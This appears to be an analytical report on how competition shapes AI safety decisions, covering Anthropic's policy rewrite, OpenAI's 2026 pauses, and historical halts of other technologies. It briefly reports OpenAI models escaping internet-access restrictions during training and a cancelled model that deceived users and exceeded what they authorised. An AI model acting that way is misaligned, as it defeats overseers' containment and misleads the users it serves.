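Anthropic made a firmer promise in 2023. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

The May 2025 version still contained a pledge of this kind. If a model in training became as capable as one that required stricter security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place. But the pledge already depended partly on what competitors did. Under a footnote, if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

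Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. It now has plans that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. The 2026 policy attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

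In the July version of the policy, Anthropic says that this situation "has not yet arisen". It relaxed its promise because of what it expected competitors to do, before any of them had forced it to.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals when it announced the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, a RAND report said security good enough to stop the most capable national spy agencies was "currently not possible". Anthropic had introduced its existing level of safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, but didn't expect the next levels to be as affordable.

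A company with no competitors would have faced the same unclear tests and unattainable security standard, but it could have kept its pledge by waiting, without worrying that someone less careful would overtake it. Competition therefore probably mattered to the decision, though it wasn't the only problem.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as the abandonment of many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version inside Anthropic, believes the specific commitments were a mistake to begin with.

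The new policy contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. The first two in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or help double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
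| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay if it needs time to do so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of the promises in the table applies when a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. In that case, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing. The first two promises also require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is unsure what they are doing. The policy resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as the other does, but firms in the model can see each other's progress.

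Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. An April revision made clear that the company might pause even when none of the listed situations applied, and another let an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request external reviews of the company's risk reports. But in July, Anthropic narrowed access to the full reports from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information was very sensitive.

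### OpenAI's August pause

Anthropic had declined to promise that it would pause, but OpenAI did pause, twice. Both pauses came after OpenAI's models got past restrictions on their internet access during testing or training.

OpenAI had a second reason for the first pause. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs involving Astra were still on hold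 when it made the announcement.

OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. If the pause delayed all of its future profits by two weeks, the value of a company worth $1.25 trillion would fall by about 0.4%, or $4.6 billion, at the 10% discount rate used earlier. That is less than half of OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter. Pausing some of its training would probably cost less, unless customers left because of it.

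The permanent changes may slow development more than the pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI could do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that work, equivalent to losing two months a year.

Anthropic did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards described in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Competitors had little chance to respond, because OpenAI seems to have announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, which is also how Fortune (2026) describes it. In early September, less than a month after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

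Competition for staff can also give companies a reason to be cautious. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics, including Heidecke, had recently left.

### The September pause and a cancelled model

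The second pause was broader but shorter. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that after an incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Its earlier argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, which was no longer true. The company decided never to resume training the model involved.

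OpenAI restarted training without internet access on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). In the meantime, it had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the few internet connections that remained, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (Business Standard).

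During a pause in training, a company can still sell models it has already trained. OpenAI launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in roughly the first week of this pause, according to the dates in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

At the end of September, OpenAI also scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less lazy than the previous one but "didn’t quite meet the bar" in these respects. Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. The decision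 may have served profit as well as safety, because few customers want software that misreports what it has done.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The timing is weak evidence about how Anthropic responds to a rival's restraint, because companies prepare launches weeks or months ahead.

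thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, proposed a better test. Anthropic already had the stronger model in Claude Opus 5.5, so it could afford to return the favour by releasing nothing more capable until the end of the year. The proposal had an exception in case OpenAI upgraded its top models or somebody else caught up.

### The releases of October and November

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Other major releases in October and November included Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

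By then, however, Google had arguably caught up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October. A truce between OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to include Google too, and Google had made no such offer. This makes the two-firm models of competition harder to apply in practice.

OpenAI's restraint was also brief. GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about two months of the planned date for the cancelled model. OpenAI maintained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. They may well have been, since OpenAI might have released both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 without them. But its customers still got a new top model roughly every two or three months.

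### Two decisions about the stock market

OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about listing their shares that autumn. In an interview published on 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called an initial public offering "ill-advised" for now and put it off until at least 2027, citing safety. The same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Altman agreed with the essay's main point. Anthropic nevertheless went ahead with its record share sale two months later.

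Randall (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that the gap between Amodei's words and Anthropic's business is hard to ignore. In the eleven months to August, Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing power, totaling 14.8 gigawatts. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown unless the companies were ready to give up their IPOs, stop adding computing power and stop training models. OpenAI had just postponed its IPO and later that month briefly stopped training its most capable models, while Anthropic did none of these things.

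Amodei was asking for all the leading companies to slow down, so Anthropic wasn't breaking a promise by continuing. It could also argue that a careful developer needs money to stay at the frontier. But that argument would justify almost any amount of fundraising, so outsiders can't use Anthropic's fundraising to judge whether the company means what it says about pacing.

OpenAI's decision to postpone its IPO looks more like a sacrifice, but the company also had commercial reasons to wait. Its finances were much weaker than Anthropic's, and a prospectus would have let investors compare the two directly. Postponing an IPO is better evidence of concern about safety when the company could have expected a good price for its shares.

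Staying private might still make it easier to slow down. Albergotti (2026) recalls in *The real reason not to IPO* that both companies were once essentially research laboratories, with no pressure over revenue or from Wall Street analysts. But OpenAI's private investors put it under similar pressure.

### How slowing down can save money

The September calls for pacing could also have been good for business. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

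Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two developers pays $5 billion to train a model, which then earns $1 billion a month until a better model replaces it. If both release a new model every six months, each earns $12 billion a year and spends $10 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. If both release one a year, each still earns $12 billion but spends only $5 billion, for a profit of $7 billion.

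If only one of them slows down, its customers leave for its rival after six months, and it makes $1 billion while the rival makes $8 billion. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but it involves no catastrophe. Two developers that cared only about money would both want a joint slowdown, but neither would want to slow down first.

A financial motive could therefore explain why executives called for everyone to slow down, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI decided to pause alone. The explanation is also weaker for companies that, like OpenAI, have already committed to paying for computers for years ahead, because longer gaps between models would save them less than they save the developers in the example. If a joint slowdown also reduced customers' demand for better AI, the savings might not cover the lost sales. AI shares fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei's essay,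 which suggests that investors worried about this.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two months after Amodei called for pacing, METR, the outside evaluator that Joe Benton had left Anthropic to join, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from using AI to help with the research.

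If AI makes researchers more productive, progress speeds up even when managers don't decide to hurry, so faster progress doesn't mean that Anthropic decided to speed up after calling for a slowdown. Anthropic would have to hold back deliberately just to keep its old pace. AI also learns well-specified tasks most easily, so progress on other tasks may be slower.

METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had apparently relied on that report when it said it had no need to pause. When METR published its November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. The redaction is a sensible precaution in a race and may even help slow competitors, but it also prevents the public from checking how fast Anthropic is moving.

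On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Less than nine months earlier, it had given up its pledge to pause. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, at which Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards than it then had. Anthropic never fully defined those safeguards, so the old policy might or might not have led to a pause. The 2026 policy calls for more security research, more monitoring of Anthropic's own work and a published risk report with outside review, all of which Anthropic can do while it continues to train new models.

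### The missing comparison

The companies made all of these decisions in a competitive industry, so none of them shows directly what the same company would have done with weaker rivals. OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading developer can sometimes stop training while others continue, but they leave open whether it could stop for six months, which would give customers more time to leave.

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote into their safety policies that a competitor's conduct could lead them to change their own safeguards. These policies support the claim that competition affects safety decisions, because a company has little to gain from inventing such a weakness, although blaming competitors is more respectable than admitting that a promise had become too hard to keep. The policies don't show how large the effect is.

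The pauses also have several possible causes. OpenAI was losing safety staff, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside checks, and a US Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. That much pressure might lead a company to pause even if it was not worried about the technology. OpenAI's rivals may also have taken the pauses into account without visibly responding. Anthropic, for example, might have released even more models if OpenAI had not held back.

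Hill and Stein could compare thousands of proteins that attracted different amounts of competition. AI has only a few frontier developers, and all of them face strong rivals, so the best available substitute might be to compare models from the same developer. Companies know when they began and finished testing each model, though they have not published these dates, and they usually have some idea of when a competitor is about to launch. If tests were consistently shorter just before rival launches, even for models of similar size and capability, that would be much stronger evidence than a few well-known cases.

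## Earlier technologies that were stopped or continued

Like AI, other technologies have promised money or fame while some of their builders saw reasons to stop. Several were successfully halted, which shows that such technologies can be slowed. It is harder to tell whether the conditions that made those halts possible also hold for AI.

### The bomb after Germany fell behind

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, began largely as a race. Physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of an Allied mission that searched German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to build one soon. General Leslie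 Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wasn't fully convinced until the following spring, and the work continued.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory, left for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he writes that he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory, so he had no reason to stay once the Germans gave up on building a bomb. He had already been shocked in March 1944, when Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

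Rotblat talked to other scientists about why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers. According to Rotblat, most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide.

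The Manhattan Project continued after the race with Germany was over, for reasons that did not involve profit, so a dangerous project can evidently keep going without it. Momentum in Hughes's sense remained. The project cost about $2 billion, most of it for factories to make the explosive material. But the war with Japan also gave the government a reason to finish that was unrelated to money already spent or anyone's reputation, so it is hard to say how much momentum mattered.

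Secrecy kept Rotblat's departure from influencing his colleagues. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could tell millions of people why he had resigned from Anthropic.

### A pause that biologists kept

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University held off on experiments with DNA from a tumour virus after a colleague warned that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. But Time's *Doomsday* reports that, two years later, other scientists were asking for the materials to do the same type of experiment.

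Berg then tried to get everyone to stop together. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter published in Science on 26 July, he and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They acknowledged that the danger was only potential and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, leaders in the new methods, who had as much to lose from a pause as anybody.

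Many scientists protested the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended using stricter containment for riskier experiments and still deferring a few kinds, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

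The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed rules in July 1976. Congress never passed a law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the rules. The rules allowed for revision as scientists learned more, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

The pause resembled the common rule in Gan's model of AI developers. Because everyone stopped, nobody lost their place to a rival. The pause also required little sacrifice, since it lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Scientists in this field could gain standing by showing restraint, and the pause did not harm the reputation of Berg, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980.

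Money played only a small part in recombinant DNA research at first, but commercial interest grew quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubts that a conference like Asilomar would work as well on newer disputes, which often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement.

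The following year Science reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the NIH rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team was competing with Harvard to copy the insulin gene, and its motive could have been insulin's commercial value or the scientific credit for being first.

### Editing embryos

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA, and the person who develops from it can pass the change on to their children. Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos in the laboratory in 2015. Three years later another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he said he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned the work, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody else has since announced the birth of a baby from an edited embryo.

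Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries prohibit creating such babies. These laws make it risky to open a clinic publicly, but they can't easily prevent a secret attempt, because the work needs only a laboratory and a cooperative fertility doctor. China punished He Jiankui after the gene-edited girls were born.

Safety concerns and technical difficulty are hard to separate in embryo editing. The standard editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of DNA and can cause large accidental changes in an embryo, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome, and few parents would pay for a procedure with that risk. The market may also be small because many couples with an inherited disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

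Investors became more interested as the tools improved. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that were considering embryo editing in 2025. Before then, Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked in the field for six years, had seen no sign that anyone wanted to use embryo editing in the clinic. A co-founder of one of the start-ups estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

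The law still constrains these companies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports on Origin Genomics. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to produce enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering such experiments. R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules instead. Restraint has lasted so far, but for most of that time no product was safe enough to sell.

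### The airliner that Congress cancelled

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. Airlines ordered 122, according to HistoryLink. Britain and France were building a competitor, Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144, which flew first. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, President Richard Nixon linked the project to national greatness and the willingness "to maintain technological leadership".

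Opponents of the supersonic transport (SST) objected to the noise and feared damage to the ozone layer and the climate. In December 1970 the Senate rejected further funding, and a compromise kept the project going only until March. The House then voted to delete $134 million for two prototypes, and on 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote*. The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* notes that the government, labour and industry had all pressed senators to keep the money. An attempt to revive the project failed in May by 58 votes to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). About 7,500 people lost their jobs.

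Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, a prestigious project, while two foreign rivals continued. The case is less informative about profit, because Boeing didn't carry on with its own money, which suggests that it didn't expect the aircraft to pay for itself. Concorde later failed commercially, and only British Airways and Air France bought it.

In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land to protect the public from sonic booms. The ban closed many routes to Concorde, a foreign competitor. A country with a large market can reduce what foreign competitors gain from developing a technology, even if it can't stop them from building it.

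That ban has lasted 53 years but may end soon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed repealing it on 2 July 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). At a suitable speed and altitude, the atmosphere can bend the sonic boom upward before it reaches the ground. The FAA hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027 (AIN, 2026). Rivalry is again one of the arguments. FLYING's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* lists keeping up with China among the aims of the presidential order behind the proposal.

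### Comparing the four cases

| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Heritable gene editing | US supersonic airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected profit** | Little for the scientists | Little at first | Uncertain, but attracting investors | Doubtful, despite 122 orders |
| **Status at stake** | Scientific and national | Scientific | Scientific | National |
| **Able competitors** | None close by late 1944 | Several laboratories | Many laboratories | Two |
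| **Visibility** | Secret | High, through publications | Low until a birth | High |
| **Who could enforce a halt** | US government | Research funders | National governments | Congress |
| **Length of restraint** | None | 7 months, then strict rules | 11 years so far, with one known breach | Project never revived; overland ban 53 years so far |

Every case involved a great deal of prestige, so prestige alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable. Competition doesn't predict the outcomes well either, since the bomb project continued without a close rival and Congress cancelled the airliner even though it had two. In the three cases of restraint, those who controlled the money or the law were willing to use that power. The US government could have stopped the bomb but wanted to finish it.

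The table has no case of private companies holding back when they were already making large profits. Expected profit was low or doubtful in all four columns. These cases are good evidence against the claim that prestige always keeps a technology going, but much weaker evidence against the same claim about profit.

### Larger temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases with more money at stake. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers technologies that people might have expected to gain substantial value from but gave up because of the harm to others.

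AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three investigations by Jeffrey Heninger. The first concerns cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists and activists have largely prevented research on it. Such cooling might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The second concerns nuclear power, which regulators and voters have restricted in many countries. Safety oversight has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third concerns trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until other trials had led to approved vaccines.

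Regulators' incentives help to explain such delays, because people blame a regulator who approves something harmful but rarely one who delays something useful. Scientific prestige also affects the pace of research. For decades, climate scientists treated deliberately cooling the planet as a taboo subject. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

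Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its improvement. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as engineers built more of them, until opposition and regulation increased costs from about 1970. Engineers then built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them more cheaply. For example, if costs fall by 20% each time total construction doubles, three doublings will cut costs by about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), a saving the industry misses if it stops building.

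AI Impacts thinks the biggest weakness of this evidence is that the people who made the decisions might not have received the benefits. A company that released a covid vaccine a month earlier would have saved many lives, but it might have sold about the same number of doses. The companies may therefore have given up little in these cases, even though society gave up a great deal.

### Grace's argument

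In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people who dismiss a slowdown as radical overlook how often societies slow technologies down. She lists technologies that she believes have substantial economic value but that concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. She is especially impressed by gene editing, because countries have avoided it without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive.

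Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than many people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Penicillin would have been enormously valuable, since about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930, and nobody was trying to hold it back.

In one of Grace's simple games about the reward for building a weapon or an AI, two players each own 10 units. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything they started with. If the rival holds back, a player loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, the player loses 6 on average by building too and 10 by holding back. Each player therefore does best by copying the other. With the same payoffs,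 building is better whatever the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is better if it is above 90%.

The game supports Grace's point that an AI race isn't inevitable, but only for players who believe the danger is very high. Most AI executives presumably don't put the danger above 45%. Her historical list also needs more investigation, since she offers it as a set of guesses and some of the technologies may have progressed slowly because they were difficult or unprofitable.

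### Why AI may be harder to stop

AI companies can keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants or the makers of vaccines could. They also earn money sooner. Genetically engineered insulin, the first drug made with recombinant DNA, reached patients eight years after the moratorium began, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn $27 billion a quarter. Annual funding for AI was around $100 billion when AI Impacts compared its cases with AI, and Alphabet alone expects to spend about twice that in 2026.

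The climate taboo worked partly because the field was young, whereas AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while it is under construction, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear reactor. Anyone who obtains a trained model can duplicate it almost for free, while someone who steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor. But developing a new frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it. In that respect, frontier AI is easier to control than embryo editing, which one scientist did in secret.

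Restraint may have to succeed more often with AI, however. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so stopping half of them prevents about half of the harm. He Jiankui's breach of the ban on editing embryos endangered the children involved and perhaps their descendants. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint that worked as well as that ban, with one known breach in 11 years, would not be enough.

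### The cases people remember

Historians and campaigners tend to remember dramatic halts and races. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists gave serious warnings about 200 technologies. Governments or scientists stopped 10 of them, another 10 became famous races, and the other 180 developed at an ordinary pace or faded away. Someone who studied only the 20 memorable cases would conclude that half of such technologies can be stopped, when the true figure would be 5%.

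AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. This is a reasonable way to discover how restraint works, but it can't establish how common restraint is. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also includes about a dozen candidates that the group had not investigated, including airships, which may simply have been worse than aeroplanes.

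Selection can also hide restraint, because a scientist who abandons a dangerous idea, or a company that rejects one early on, may leave no record. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by choosing a past year, listing every technology that scientists were publicly warning about at the time, and finding out what happened to each. Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled a longer list of cases and rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to AI, but he describes those ratings as subjective.

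## Company structures meant to limit the profit motive

In the earlier cases, the people who controlled the funding or the law chose restraint. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to build restraint into their companies by giving a board or a trust the power to turn down profit. OpenAI's board used its power in 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a comparable test.

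### OpenAI's capped profits

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that the directors soon decided donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and research into a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The nonprofit also dropped the words about financial return from its mission.

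The new company limited what investors and staff could receive. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. It also warned investors that they could lose their entire investment and should view it "in the spirit of a donation".

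A 100-fold cap on returns makes no difference to an investor who hopes for 20 or 50 times their money. Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, and its stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, roughly ten times as much. Investors would gain nothing from growth beyond the cap, however, so it could have weakened the incentive to win if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable.

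### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman because their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and investors could not replace them. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, heard the news only moments before the public did.

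The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter write that worries about hasty commercialisation were apparently part of the reason. But a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the decision found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. It is therefore unclear whether the board was putting safety before profit, and the episode is a better test of whether it could enforce a decision that staff and investors strongly opposed.

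Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. On 19 November the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

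The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November the board gave in, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors controlled the company, but they could not make anyone work there. The staff had the skills, and Microsoft had the computers and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, especially after its technology chief, Kevin Scott, promised to match their pay. If the directors had held firm, much of the research would probably have continued at Microsoft, under a board that answers to shareholders. This is an example of what Hughes called momentum, because the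 skills and equipment could outlast the company that had assembled them.

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead a few months after he returned. The sale gave employees a strong reason to sign the letter, but the board had also explained very little, many of them admired Altman, and refusing to sign meant standing apart from nearly all their colleagues. It is unclear from the letter how many would have signed without any shares to sell.

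Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson, that directors who answer to nobody can harm both investors and their own cause. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever overrode the decision the following year and gave the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel.

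Altman stayed at OpenAI, while Sutskever and other researchers known for their concern about safety eventually left. Fried and Reiter suspect that this made the company less safe. That is plausible, but two cases are a small sample, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the directors had never acted. The company's two pauses in 2026 came long after most of those researchers had left.

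### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the profit cap and end the nonprofit's control. Fried and Reiter link the plan partly to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. But OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talks with them, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

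OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation without a cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it and the right to more shares if the valuation rose far enough. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%.

The attorneys general set several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the company.
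- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The chair of that committee cannot sit on the company's board.

Investors therefore got the cap on their profits removed, but state officials preserved the limit on investors' control. How well that limit works depends on who runs the Foundation, and when the new structure took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The Foundation also had a stake in the company worth $130 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, so a costly delay would leave it with less to give away. Under the old caps, the nonprofit would have received everything above the limit if the company were extremely successful, but now it receives about a quarter at any level of success.

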